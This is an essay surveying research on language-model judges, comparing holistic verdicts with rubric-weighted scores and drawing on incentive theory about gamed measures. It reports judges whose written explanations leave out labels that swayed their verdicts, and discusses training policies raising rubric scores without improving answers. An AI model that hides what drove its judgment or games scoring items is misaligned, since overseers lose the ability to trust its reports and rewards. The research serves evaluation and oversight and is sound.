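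Essay scoring seems well suited to comparing holistic scores with separate scores for each criterion, because teachers use both. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) tested five open models on three collections of student essays. Agreement with human ratings was highest on the collection with one overall score per essay. The paper measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and counts large misses more heavily than small ones.

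| Collection | Human scores | Best agreement, trait names or a bare scale | Best agreement, full rubric text |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0 | One overall score | .53 | .60 |
| DREsS | Three traits | .41 | .39 |
| ELLIPSE | Six traits | .32 | .24 |

This isn't evidence that a holistic verdict beats a formula, because the collections differ in their students, raters and scales, and no formula combined the trait scores. The human ratings in ELLIPSE may also be hard to match, since Rao and Callison-Burch's judges did badly on that collection too.

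The effect of the full rubric text is easier to interpret because the essays stayed the same. It improved agreement with human ratings on overall scores and usually reduced it on trait scores. For Llama 3.1 70B, the best model on all three collections, agreement changed along with severity. The full text brought its average ASAP score from 0.39 points too low to almost exactly right, but it made the ELLIPSE scores harsher, from 0.66 to 0.83 points too low. Kucia and colleagues suggest estimating this kind of offset from a small set of human-scored essays and correcting for it. Adding a constant to every score wouldn't change the ranking of essays, so the correction matters more for applying a pass mark than for choosing between two answers.

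*Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) uses essays that people had scored both overall and by trait. On one argumentative assignment, whether the models agreed more with people on trait scores or overall scores depended on the model. GPT-4o's rankings agreed slightly more with people's on four of five traits (.45 to .50) than on the overall score (.44). Llama 3.1 70B's agreed more on the overall score (.58) than on any trait (.49 to .56). Scoring each trait in a separate request raised each model's agreement with people on four of the five traits, by less than .05 each time.

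When Huynh and colleagues also added background information and three sample essays to the trait prompts, GPT-4o's agreement rose to between .47 and .55, while Llama's fell on most traits. A rubric tuned on one judge may therefore need retesting when a developer switches to another.

Judges can still match people on many individual items. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues, 2026) used 631 German-language answers by economics and medical students, with 103 rubric items. For 91 of these items, replacing one human rater with the best combination of model and prompt kept agreement among the raters at least as high as before. The researchers chose from 15 models and 523 prompt configurations, so luck may explain some of the best combination's success.

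### Changing only the formula

Researchers have to keep the items and the marks the same to isolate the effect of the formula. Qian and colleagues did this and compared four ways of calculating the total. The simplest was a weighted sum, using a model's ratings of each item's importance from 1 to 5. The second arranged the items in a hierarchy and combined scores within each branch first. The other two used a different weighting scheme, designed to keep correlated items from counting too much, with one applying it to the flat list and the other to the hierarchy.

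| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 73.2% | 73.0% |
| Hierarchy | 72.6% | 71.3% |
| Weighted sum, other weights | 72.2% | 73.3% |
| Hierarchy, other weights | 72.5% | 71.3% |

The percentages measure how often a judge chose the answer that people preferred. No scheme was better for both judges, and the simplest was either the best or within 0.3 points of the best. This fits Dawes's results on random and equal weights. The hierarchy seems more useful before aggregation. In all six tests, the judge was better at identifying exactly which items an answer failed when it saw the broader heading above each item.

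All four arms in Qian and colleagues' study used a formula, and their result shows that the choice among these formulas matters little. It doesn't show whether any of them beats a holistic verdict, because no arm had a judge weigh the same marks and return an overall verdict.

A formula can still make judgments worse if it discards too much information. In some comparisons, Huynh and colleagues ranked one essay above another only if it was at least as good on every trait and better on at least one. This avoids choosing weights, but an essay that is much better on four traits and slightly worse on the fifth can't be ranked above the other. They report that cautious rules like this tended to lower agreement between model judges and people.

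### Weighting items by the judge's certainty

Pan and colleagues make a stronger claim for weights, arguing that an item should count for less when the judge is unsure how to mark it. In their example about a nervous job applicant, one answer gives warm, practical advice and the other is correct but curt. The judge wrongly credits the curt answer with an empathetic tone, which puts it ahead four points to three when the five items are weighted equally.

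The judge answers six differently worded prompts about each item, and the majority vote becomes the mark. The method then weights the mark by comparing its vote split with those of about 2,000 earlier marks for which the right answer is known. For each earlier mark, it calculates the distance between the share of "yes" votes and the right answer, coded as 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". It calculates the same distance for the new mark, using the majority vote in place of the right answer. The new mark's weight is approximately the share of earlier distances that are at least as large as this one.

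Suppose all six prompts produce a "yes" for one item and four of the six do for another. The first item's vote share is at distance 0 from its mark, so the item has a weight of 1. The second item's vote share is at distance 1/3. If 20 percent of the earlier marks were off by 1/3 or more, the second item has a weight of about 0.2. This procedure is a form of conformal prediction, a family of methods that use past errors to measure uncertainty.

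The method beat equal weights for all three main judges on all five sets of answer pairs. Two further tests separated the effect of the better marks from the effect of the new weights. The averages below cover the 15 combinations of judge and set.

| Change from one reading and equal weights | Average gain, percentage points | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote for the marks only | 1.2 | −0.2 to 5.7 |
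| Certainty weights only | 2.7 | 0.8 to 9.1 |
| Both | 4.7 | 1.5 to 13.4 |

This result can be reconciled with Qian and colleagues' finding that changing the weights brought almost no benefit, if reweighting existing marks does little and asking the judge for more information does more. Qian and colleagues' formulas used only the original marks. Pan and colleagues asked the judge again in different words, even in the weights-only test, so their formula also used information about whether each mark was stable. In the terms of the older literature, they added a cue. Some of the gain may also come from ties, which earned half credit, because equal weights on a handful of items often produce tied scores and certainty weights seldom do.

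The method also weights items by certainty rather than importance. If a judge is uncertain whether an answer conveys the urgency of a symptom, that item gets little weight even when it matters most to the patient. The method doesn't protect against confident mistakes either, since a unanimous but wrong vote gets full weight. Its mathematical guarantee is only that correct marks will rarely have very low weights, provided the new cases resemble the earlier ones.

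Confident mistakes may also be hard to catch with a different judge. Rao and Callison-Burch examined the errors that Jev, a rubric-marking classifier, made most confidently. Their three language-model judges gave the same wrong mark 96 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent expected if the errors were independent. Human raters had disagreed on some of these items, so a few of the "errors" may be defensible readings.

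All of these gains are much smaller than the effect of the rubric. On RubricBench, certainty weighting raised accuracy by 1.5 to 2.8 points with the human-checked rubrics, while replacing those rubrics with model-written ones lowered accuracy by about 25 to 28 points.

### How the human label can favour one method

Whether a judge or a weighted sum agrees with human ratings depends on what the raters were asked. In the earlier nine-item example, answer A omits the essential point but includes six optional extras, and the weighted sum ranks it slightly above answer B. A teacher's total from a marking scheme would agree with the sum, so a judge that prefers B would be scored as wrong. A doctor asked for an overall preference might choose B because A lacks the essential point, and the same judge would then be scored as right and the sum as wrong.

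The bias can be large. Suppose people's overall ratings correlate .80 with the weighted sum of their own marks. A formula with perfect marks and the same weights would correlate 1.00 with the sum but only .80 with the overall ratings. A holistic judge that perfectly copied the overall ratings would correlate 1.00 with them but only .80 with the sum. So each method would look better on its own kind of label, even though neither had made an error.

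RiceChem is a collection of 1,240 college chemistry answers that teaching assistants graded with yes-or-no rubric items. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch inferred the item weights from the final grades and found that a weighted sum explained at least 98.5 percent of the variation in grades on three of the four questions. A test against those grades would favour a formula over holistic judgment, because a formula produced them.

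HelpSteer2 is a set of assistant replies rated by humans. Its raters scored correctness separately, but those scores correlate .94 with their scores for overall helpfulness. A judge that marked only factual correctness, as the item asks, could therefore be scored as less accurate. If the human scores contain a halo effect, a judge with a similar halo will agree with them better, which may also be why mode of marking is hard to evaluate on this dataset.

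In Zhang's study, changing the labels reversed a result. The general rubric beat the list of the answer's claims for all four judges when the labels counted the omission of anything in the reference as a fault. One person then relabelled 60 answers from one of the sets by hand, penalizing omissions less, and on those answers the list of claims did better for every judge. The sample is small and had only one labeller, but the judges' task and the answers hadn't changed.

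Gunjal and colleagues' altered answers partly avoid both biases, because the label comes from a known fault rather than a total or an overall preference. Researchers could use the same approach, with faults of varying importance, to compare a formula with a holistic verdict. But this would test only the faults someone had thought to introduce, and a holistic judge's main advantage is supposed to be noticing faults that nobody anticipated.

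## What drives a model's overall verdict

A holistic judge can notice faults that aren't on a checklist, but it can also react to an answer's tone or position in the prompt, and the verdict alone doesn't show which of these influenced it. The judge's written reasons help only if the verdict depends on them. Researchers have tested whether it does by comparing verdicts with the judge's own scores on individual items, and by changing an irrelevant detail to see whether the verdict changes too.

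### How far item scores explain the verdict

Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, measured what they call schematic adherence, the share of the variation in a judge's verdicts that its own item scores can explain. They used Arena-Hard Auto, a set of 500 difficult user questions on which a judge compares each model's answer with a baseline answer. The judge first compared the two answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, using a five-step scale from much better to much worse, and then gave an overall verdict on the same scale. It did both in one response, so it had already written its item scores when it reached the verdict.

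The researchers then fitted a regression:

verdict = b₀ + b₁·correctness + b₂·completeness + b₃·safety + b₄·conciseness + b₅·style + error

The weights are chosen to make the errors as small as possible overall. The share explained, R², is 1 minus the variance of the errors divided by the variance of the verdicts. An R² of 1 means the item scores predict every verdict exactly, and an R² of 0 means they don't help predict the verdicts. The square root of R² is the lens model's consistency term, Rs, with the judge's own scores as the cues. A second regression added squares and products of the scores to allow for patterns such as a judge that gave weight to style only when the answer was correct. Schematic adherence is the higher of the two results.

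| Judge | Explained by a weighted sum | Explained with squares and products | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 70% | 74% | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52% | 55% | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, reasoning first | 46% | 48% | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, no reasoning | 37–38% | 39–40% | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, reasoning first | 26% | 29% | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, no reasoning | 7–10% | 10–13% | 87.4–90.5% |

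In DeepSeek's worst result, its item scores explained less than 10 percent of the variation. Adding squares and products of the scores explained only two to four percentage points more for any judge, so simple interactions between the items don't account for the gap. All four judges are well behind current models, which may do better.

Part of the gap may come from the task. Judges were instructed to decide how much each quality should count "for this particular task and knowledge domain". A judge that followed this instruction would change its weights from question to question, while the regression fits one set of weights to all questions. Suppose a judge decides mathematics questions purely on correctness and requests for stories purely on style, with equal numbers of each. Every verdict follows from the item scores, but if the two scores are unrelated and vary equally, the regression explains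 only half the variation in the verdicts.

Missing data may also explain some of DeepSeek's poor result, though probably not most of it. When the software couldn't find a score in a judge's output, it recorded no preference. This happened with 13 to 17 percent of DeepSeek's item scores when the model didn't reason first, but with fewer than one in a thousand of GPT-4o-mini's.

When many verdicts were combined into a ranking of models, however, the item scores explained 99.8 percent of the variation. Feuer and colleagues argue that the ranking method hides the uncertainty in the underlying verdicts. Averaging over hundreds of questions would also cancel many of the judge's departures from its item scores, and five weights can fit a dozen or so models very closely. A ranking can therefore look orderly even when the individual verdicts behind it are unpredictable.

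### Bias, noise or knowledge

*Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026) cites schematic adherence values from 0.10 to 0.74 and treats the unexplained part of the verdict as implicit bias. It defines bias as a systematic departure from ideal judgment that depends on factors outside the rubric. Its remedy shrinks a judge's scores towards a central value and adds random noise, which limits how much biases of the measured size can affect the result.

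On this definition, a judge that marks down the bicarbonate answer for recommending a harmful second drug is biased, because no rubric item mentions the drug. In the lens model, the same markdown would raise C, the term for departures that improve accuracy. R² can't distinguish such departures from bias, because its calculation doesn't take into account whether verdicts were right.

Trusted labels could show whether a judge's overall verdict contains useful information beyond its item scores. A researcher would first run the judge several times on each answer and average the verdicts, which removes most of the random variation. They would then find pairs of answers with identical item scores but different average verdicts, and ask experts which answer in each pair is better. If the experts prefer the answer with the higher average verdict in about half the pairs, the verdict adds nothing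 useful to the item scores. If they prefer it in 70 percent of pairs, the verdict reflects something about quality that the items miss, and a formula using only those items would lose it.

The experts would have to consider the whole answer rather than fill in the same rubric. If the experts might share the judge's biases, researchers could instead plant known faults, as Gunjal and colleagues did, but choose faults that no rubric item covers. Feuer and colleagues did not compare the verdicts with trusted labels, so we can't tell from their results how much of the unexplained variation reflected knowledge.

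### Labels that should not matter

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) looks for influences that judges leave out of their explanations. Six judges compared 100 pairs of answers to factual questions from the ELI5 dataset and 100 pairs of stories and other creative writing from LitBench. After each pair, the prompt gave an invented fact about each text, for example that one dated from 2025 and the other from 1950. The researchers then swapped the two facts and asked again, without changing the texts or their order. Each time, the judge chose a winner and briefly explained why.

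The table shows the results for creative writing. The shift is the first text's win rate with the favoured label minus its win rate with the other label, in percentage points. "Mentioned" is the share of explanations that referred to the label.

| Judge | Shift towards "2025" over "1950" | Mentioned | Shift towards "educated" over "uneducated" author | Mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0% | 8 | 1.5% |
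| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 1% | 19 | 3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 0% | 35 | 6.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 | 5% | 74 | 13% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0% | 65 | 1.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 0% | 46 | 5.5% |

Claude 3 Haiku's choices depended heavily on the supposed date, but none of its explanations mentioned the date. Other explanations mentioned a label that made little difference. On the factual questions, 46 percent of Qwen's explanations and 25 percent of Gemma's referred to the authors' supposed ethnicity, but the shifts were only −3 and 0, respectively.

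These shifts are net figures. If swapping the labels changes 10 verdicts in one direction and 8 in the other, the shift is 2, although 18 verdicts changed. The labels may have affected more verdicts than the table shows, so the small shifts for gender and ethnicity don't prove that those labels had no effect.

A judge might also have good reason to use some of the labels, since an explanation from 1950 could be out of date and an expert is more likely to be right. This defence is weaker for stories, but the average shift was larger there than on factual questions (23 points against 18), and judges mentioned the labels less often (2 percent of their explanations against 10). The prompt asked for only a brief explanation, which may have led judges to leave some influences out. Even so, someone who relied on the judges' explanations to learn what drove these verdicts would have missed most of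 the labels' effect.

### Consistent but biased

Language-model judges are somewhat inconsistent, but most of their error seems to be stable.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 judges score 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, three times each. Differences in the essays and their set topics accounted for 60 percent of the variance in scores. Differences in the judges' harshness accounted for 17 percent, and stable disagreements about particular essays for another 14 percent. Variation between runs accounted for only 8 percent.

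On these figures, random variation is about 9 percent of the variance in a typical judge's own scores. If one run correlates .50 with human scores, averaging an unlimited number of runs would raise that only to about .53. Much of the random variation was avoidable, because Sunkavalli used a setting that adds randomness. Switching it off removed 38 to 100 percent of the variation, depending on the judge, but the large differences in harshness remained. On a scale of 0 to 1,000, the harshest judge averaged 189 points below the human scores and the most lenient averaged 30 above.

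A judge can be almost perfectly repeatable and still have an obvious bias. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on pairs of answers, showing each pair in both orders. Qwen 3 8B had a test-retest reliability of .99, but it chose the answer in one position about 69 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for an unbiased judge. Gemini 2.5 Flash was nearly as repeatable and chose its favoured position about 62 percent of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 had almost no position bias. The bias was generally worse on harder questions. Swapping the answers changed the typical judge's verdict on 9 percent of pairs from MT-Bench, a set of chat questions, and 17 percent from JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct.

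To separate bias from noise, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, counted how many verdicts in 100 changed after an irrelevant edit, then subtracted the number that changed when they sent the same prompt twice. By this measure, swapping the answers changed 37 verdicts in 100 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o. It changed no more than 6 for any of the five 2026 judges, which included GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

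Position bias has therefore almost disappeared from these newer judges, but they reacted at least as strongly as the older ones to an emotional tone or an invented citation. Some of these reactions may be reasonable. The language model that wrote the emotional versions may have made the answers less clear, and some of the invented citations were implausible enough to deserve suspicion.

A steady judge may also be missing changes that matter. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, asked seven judges whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence, then made small edits to the claims. Some edits only reordered or reformatted the text. Others made the claim stronger or broader, such as by changing "in this basin" to "in all basins", and human annotators confirmed that the new version claimed too much. The judges kept their verdicts after 94.5 percent of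 the harmless edits but changed them after only 32 percent of the edits that mattered. They did worst when an edit removed a hedge such as "may", changing their verdicts 21 percent of the time. These percentages depend partly on how the judges' graded scores were turned into verdicts. The researchers set the cutoff so that judges would ignore at least 90 percent of harmless edits.

### Using the whole range of possible scores

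Before a language model writes a score, it assigns a probability to every score it could give. The usual practice is to take the most probable one. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared this with averaging all the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. In their example, two stories both have 5 out of 5 as their most probable score, but the first averages 3.84 and the second 3.31.

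The average was more accurate than the top score in 92 of 120 comparisons across four judges. When GPT-4o rated answers one at a time without writing reasons first, using the average raised its accuracy on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs, from 84 to 88 percent. Nearly all of that gain came from ties. The top scores tied on 17 percent of pairs, and each tie earned half credit. The average chose the right answer on 72 percent of those pairs, which added about 3.7 points.

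A weighted sum of rubric items also makes finer distinctions than a whole-number rating, because even seven items can produce dozens of different scores. Some of the accuracy that a study credits to a formula may come from these finer distinctions. A fair comparison would let the holistic judge use its average score, but Norman and colleagues report that most of the providers in their study don't release the probabilities needed to calculate it.

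Wang and colleagues also found that asking judges to write their reasons first concentrated the probabilities on fewer scores. When they used average scores, judges did better without written reasons in 30 of 40 comparisons. Yet *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that removing written reasons made verdicts less consistent. Both results make sense if writing an explanation commits a judge to one view of the answer, whether or not that view is right.

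Model judges have less noise to remove than human experts, so a formula could gain more by keeping their stable biases out of the overall verdict, but only if those biases don't also affect the item scores.

### Item scores that move together

Lukassen and colleagues came close to testing this with eight typed decision models, most of which are language models adapted to return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. In one version, the model chose which of two answers was better overall. In another, it compared the answers separately on six qualities, such as helpfulness and accuracy, and a program averaged the six probabilities.

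Averaging separate judgments did not generally protect against bias. Across all the bias tests, the models wrongly reacted to irrelevant edits on an average of 11.1 prompts in 100 beyond chance when they gave an overall verdict, and on 11.5 when a program averaged their six judgments. With averaging, the rate rose slightly in six models, stayed the same in one and fell from 11.8 to 7.7 in another. The edits must have affected the separate judgments too. Judgments on more specific rubric items might be less affected than judgments on broad qualities like helpfulness.

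If one impression affects several item scores, those scores will move together. Feuer and colleagues found rank correlations above .93 between most pairs of their five qualities. By the earlier formula for a plain sum, if five such scores each correlated .30 with the outcome, their sum would correlate only .31, so the total is hardly more accurate than a single item.

Some of the correlation is probably real. The models compared ranged from OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022, to GPT-4, and a model that writes nonsense scores badly on every quality. Averages for whole models also tend to correlate more strongly than scores for single answers. If the scores for single answers also correlated .93, changing weights could not explain much of the variation that the regressions missed. In the earlier example of a judge that switches between correctness and style, the regression would then explain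 more than 96 percent of the variation instead of half.

Sunkavalli estimated the halo effect by removing from the scores what the essay's overall quality and the judge's harshness would predict, then correlating the remainders across the exam's five skills. The correlation averaged .26 across the 12 judges, where 0 would mean no halo. Scoring each skill in a separate request lowered the median correlation from .31 to .16 among six cheaper judges. But reducing the halo may not improve accuracy, since Rao and Callison-Burch found that separate scoring usually made little difference to it.

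It is still unclear whether language models show more halo than people. Sunkavalli's planned comparison suggested that they do, but the model judges and the human raters had scored different essays in different languages. When both scored the same English essays, the median judge had a halo of .19 on one set and .37 on another, while the human raters ranged from .36 to .59. Sunkavalli ran this second comparison after seeing the first result and treats the question as open.

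Specific items probably leave less room for a general impression. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reports that the choice of judge accounted for only 0.2 percent of the variance in exam scores when judges had a rubric. Nearly all of the rubric's effect came from the official answer it contained. Without the rubric, scores rose and differed more between judges. In Sunkavalli's study, where judges scored broad writing skills, differences in harshness alone accounted for 17 percent of the variance. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but the contrast is in the expected direction.

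### What a person can check

The three designs for a judge let people inspect and dispute different things.

| Design | What a person can see | What a person can dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric-free verdict | The rating and any written reasons | The rating as a whole |
| Implicit aggregation | The rubric, the rating and any written reasons | The choice of items, but not how much each one counted |
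| Explicit aggregation | The rubric, every mark and every weight | Any item, mark or weight |

Explicit aggregation also lets a person correct the score. For example, if the judge was wrong to fail the bicarbonate answer on its dose, correcting that error raises the score from 0.81 to 1.

But the arithmetic doesn't show why the judge gave the mark. It may have compared the recommended 390 mEq with the 150 in the rubric, or it may have formed a poor impression of the answer and marked it down. Asking the judge for its reasons may not settle this, because Marioriyad and colleagues found that an explanation can leave out what changed the verdict.

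When scores are correlated, a breakdown can mislead even if the sum is correct. Suppose an answer's poor style lowers a judge's scores for correctness, completeness and safety as well as for style. The breakdown then lists four faults, although the answer has only one. A developer might respond by making the model more cautious, to fix a safety problem that doesn't exist.

A specific item, such as the one on the dose, largely avoids this difficulty because a person can check the mark without knowing how the judge reached it. Checking a vaguer item, such as "genuinely helpful", takes another holistic judgment. The transparency of explicit aggregation therefore depends as much on how specific the items are as on the formula.

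For vaguer items, developers could apply the label-swapping method to individual marks. They would change an answer's tone or remove a citation without altering anything relevant to the item, then check whether the mark changed. The same test works on an overall rating, but a change in the rating wouldn't show which part of the assessment the edit had affected.

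## Theory of scores that the scored party tries to raise

Most comparisons of formulas with experts have involved people who weren't responding to the scoring. When a score decides someone's pay or loan, that person has a reason to raise it, and a cue that used to predict the outcome may stop predicting it. This is known as Goodhart's law, after a 1975 remark by the economist Charles Goodhart. Economists and computer scientists have worked out when the problem arises and how to choose weights that allow for it. They mostly assume that the person being scored weighs a reward against what it takes to earn it. A policy in training doesn't do this, so some of their results apply to AI oversight better than others.

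### Rewarding one task out of two

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing to drill the basic skills on the test. The paper shows that the opponents can be right even if the test measures basic skills perfectly, because a bonus also changes how people divide their attention.

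A constructed example follows their model. Without a bonus, a teacher willingly spends 10 hours a week on basic skills and 10 on reasoning, and the school can measure only the basic skills. Let x be the change in hours spent on basic skills and y the change in hours spent on reasoning. The burden on the teacher, in dollars, is

cost = ½x² + ½y² + ½xy

Because of the last term, extra hours on one task make hours on the other more tiring. If the school pays a bonus of a dollars for each hour of basic skills, the teacher does best with x = 4a/3 and y = −2a/3. Each $3 increase in the hourly bonus therefore adds four hours of basic skills and removes two hours of reasoning. Suppose an hour of either is worth $6 to the school, which also has to compensate the teacher for the added burden.

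| Bonus per hour | Hours on basic skills | Hours on reasoning | Value of the change | Added burden | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 10 | 10 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| $3 | 14 | 8 | $12 | $6 | $6 |
| $6 | 18 | 6 | $24 | $24 | $0 |
| $9 | 22 | 4 | $36 | $54 | −$18 |

The best bonus here is $3, and a $6 bonus eliminates the gain. If the tasks didn't compete, the best bonus would be $6, the full value of an hour. If an hour of reasoning were worth $12, the best bonus would be zero. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's general formula, the best bonus is lower still when the measure is noisy and the worker dislikes risk.

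They also describe a home remodeler whose attention to detail is essential but can't be measured. The best contract in that case has no performance pay, not even for finishing on time. Another of their remedies is to give the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people, so that a bonus for one can't draw effort away from the other.

In rubric training, the unmeasured task is any quality that no item covers. Gains on the scored items could come at the expense of these qualities even though a policy doesn't get tired, because its answers have limited length and each training update changes the same network that produces everything else. The fixed wage has no good equivalent in training, because a teacher on a fixed wage still teaches reasoning, while a policy that gets the same score for every answer learns nothing from it. The nearest substitute is to train less hard on the score.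 A holistic verdict has an advantage over a rubric because it can give some credit for any quality the judge notices.

### Adding a supervisor's judgment

Firms face a similar choice between a measure and an overall assessment. *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, working paper 1993, journal article 1994) describes measures that failed when used alone. Division managers at Heinz received bonuses only if earnings rose from the year before, so they shifted the timing of shipments and paid in advance for services. Sears paid its car mechanics based on the profits from repairs, and they misled customers into buying unnecessary repairs. Lincoln Electric, which makes welding equipment, also paid for measured output, but in a typical year half of a worker's pay came from a bonus based on managers' assessment of qualities such as cooperation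 and dependability.

In the model, managers can see a worker's true contribution but can't prove it in court, so a contract can refer only to an imperfect measure. Effort raises the measure at a rate μ, which averages 1 but varies from day to day, and the worker knows each day's rate in advance. When μ is 2, effort raises the measure twice as much as it raises the true contribution. When μ is 0, effort doesn't raise the measure at all. If the right bonus for a perfect measure is 1, the best bonus for this one is

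1 / (1 + variance of μ)

If μ is 0 or 2 with equal probability, its variance is 1 and the best bonus for the measure is 0.5. If μ is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, its variance is 0.25 and the best bonus is 0.8. When the firm also pays a bonus b for the managers' assessment, the best bonus for the measure is multiplied by (1 − b). For example, if the variance is 1 and b is 0.6, the best bonus for the measure falls from 0.5 to 0.2.

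A b of 1 would make the measure unnecessary, but the firm may break its promise, since no court can enforce it. The firm will pay only if the worker's continued trust is worth more than the money it would save. A good measure can make subjective bonuses impossible, because a firm that could manage well with the measure alone has little to lose by breaking its promise. But if the measure is too poor to support a profitable contract on its own, improving it makes the relationship more valuable, so the firm can credibly promise a larger subjective bonus.

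The problem of broken promises doesn't arise when the scored party is a policy, so a developer can give a holistic verdict as much weight as they like. But the main version of the model assumes that managers assess the contribution perfectly, whereas language-model judges react to things like an emotional tone or an invented citation. If training can raise the verdict without improving the answer, the verdict is also a distorted measure and should get less weight for the same reason.

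### Rules that applicants can see

Computer scientists study a related problem called strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes it as a game between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people, and the Contestant can then change their own features, at a cost, before the Jury applies the rule. The Jury wants to classify people by their original features.

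For example, the number of books in a child's home predicts success at school, but if a school used it for admissions, parents could buy books just to raise the count. Suppose the school wants children from homes with more than 100 books, and every family would pay up to the price of 50 books for a place. If the school requires 100 books, every family that starts with more than 50 can get in. If it requires 150, only families that start with more than 100 will buy the rest. The school then admits exactly the children it wanted, but some of their parents have had to buy books only to qualify.

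Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for finding good rules when costs have this simple structure, in which the cost of each state doesn't depend on how someone reached it. On data about review spam from a Brazilian social network, their method beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and the estimates of the spammers' costs were rough. For arbitrary costs, they prove that even coming close to the best rule is computationally intractable in general. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this to rules that are only locally optimal, which no small change would improve. If two classes of problems are different, as theorists believe, no fast method can always find such a rule. These are worst-case results, so a developer may still find a good rule in a particular case.

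Raising the requirement works in the book example because all families would pay for the same number of books. If some families could get books for free, their children would meet a requirement of 150 however few books the family started with, and a higher requirement would exclude children the school wanted.

### How much weight a manipulable cue should get

These differences in people's ability to game a rule are central to Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*. In their model, the designer sees a cue, such as the content of a website, and wants to estimate its natural level, the value it would have had without gaming. Gaming adds an amount that depends on the weight the designer puts on the cue and on the person's gaming ability:

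cue = natural level + weight × gaming ability

Suppose natural level and gaming ability are unrelated and each has a variance of 1. If everything is measured from its average and the designer's estimate is the weight times the cue, the average squared error is (1 − weight)² + weight⁴. The first term is the loss from underusing the cue, and the second is the loss from gaming.

| Weight on the cue | Weight a regression on the resulting data would suggest | Average squared error |
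|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

A designer who fits the rule to data from before any gaming will choose a weight of 1, which is no better than ignoring the cue. Refitting the rule each time people respond eventually leads to 0.68. A weight of 0.59 is better still, but the designer has to stick to it even though the latest data will always seem to justify a higher one. Frankel and Kartik prove that, under fairly general conditions, the best weight is lower than the one refitting leads to. In this example, though, most of the improvement comes from lowering the weight from 1 to 0.68.

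Dawes found that the choice of weights hardly affected accuracy, but the people in his data weren't responding to the weights. Here the weights change the cues, so a developer should reduce the weight of rubric items that an answer can meet without getting better, such as a general call for caution. The model treats all manipulation as pure gaming, but an answer can meet some items only by getting better. For example, the only way to meet the item on the bicarbonate dose is to recommend the right dose, so there is no reason to discount it.

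### A field experiment in Kenya

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, tested weights of this kind on 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. Some digital lenders in Kenya use applicants' phone activity to decide whom to lend to. The researchers built an app like those lenders' apps, which recorded phone use and paid participants small weekly rewards.

In some weeks everyone received a flat payment, which showed how they normally used their phones. In others the app paid for a single behaviour, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call, which showed how easily people could change it. The researchers then built rules for guessing traits such as income, each using at most three behaviours. The standard rules were fitted to normal phone use, while the robust rules also allowed for how people would change their phone use in response.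 For income, the standard rule deducted 0.40 cents for each text sent, while the robust rule deducted only 0.11 cents because texts were much easier to increase than calls. The credit for each outgoing call fell only from 0.63 to 0.54 cents.

In the final stage, the app offered people up to 1,000 shillings if it predicted, for example, that they had a high income. The researchers randomly assigned the type of rule and whether people saw its formula with a calculator for working out their earnings. The table shows the typical gap between what the rule paid people and what they should have received given their actual traits, averaged across traits.

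| | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Normal phone use | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Reward offered, formula hidden | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Reward offered, formula shown | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Showing the formula increased the standard rule's error by 23 percent. With its formula shown, the robust rule's error was only 9 percent higher than that of the hidden standard rule. When both formulas were shown, the robust rule's error was 11 percent lower than the standard rule's. That difference was statistically significant, but the difference for income alone was not.

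The cues were weak, which limits how far the result generalises. Phone use explained only about 3 percent of the variation in income or in intelligence test scores. Even without gaming, a rule for those traits was barely better than paying everyone the same amount. But the experiment shows that a designer can measure how easy each cue is to change and use the results to choose better weights. Developers could do something similar by briefly training a policy on one rubric item at a time, then having experts check whether the answers improved along with the marks.

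### Whether hiding the rule helps

The Kenyan results could also support keeping rules hidden. When people saw the formula, 75 percent of the estimated changes in behaviour were in the direction that paid more. When they didn't see it, 61 percent were in the direction that paid less. One could argue that a holistic verdict has the protection of a hidden rule, because nobody can state its weights, whereas anyone can read a rubric.

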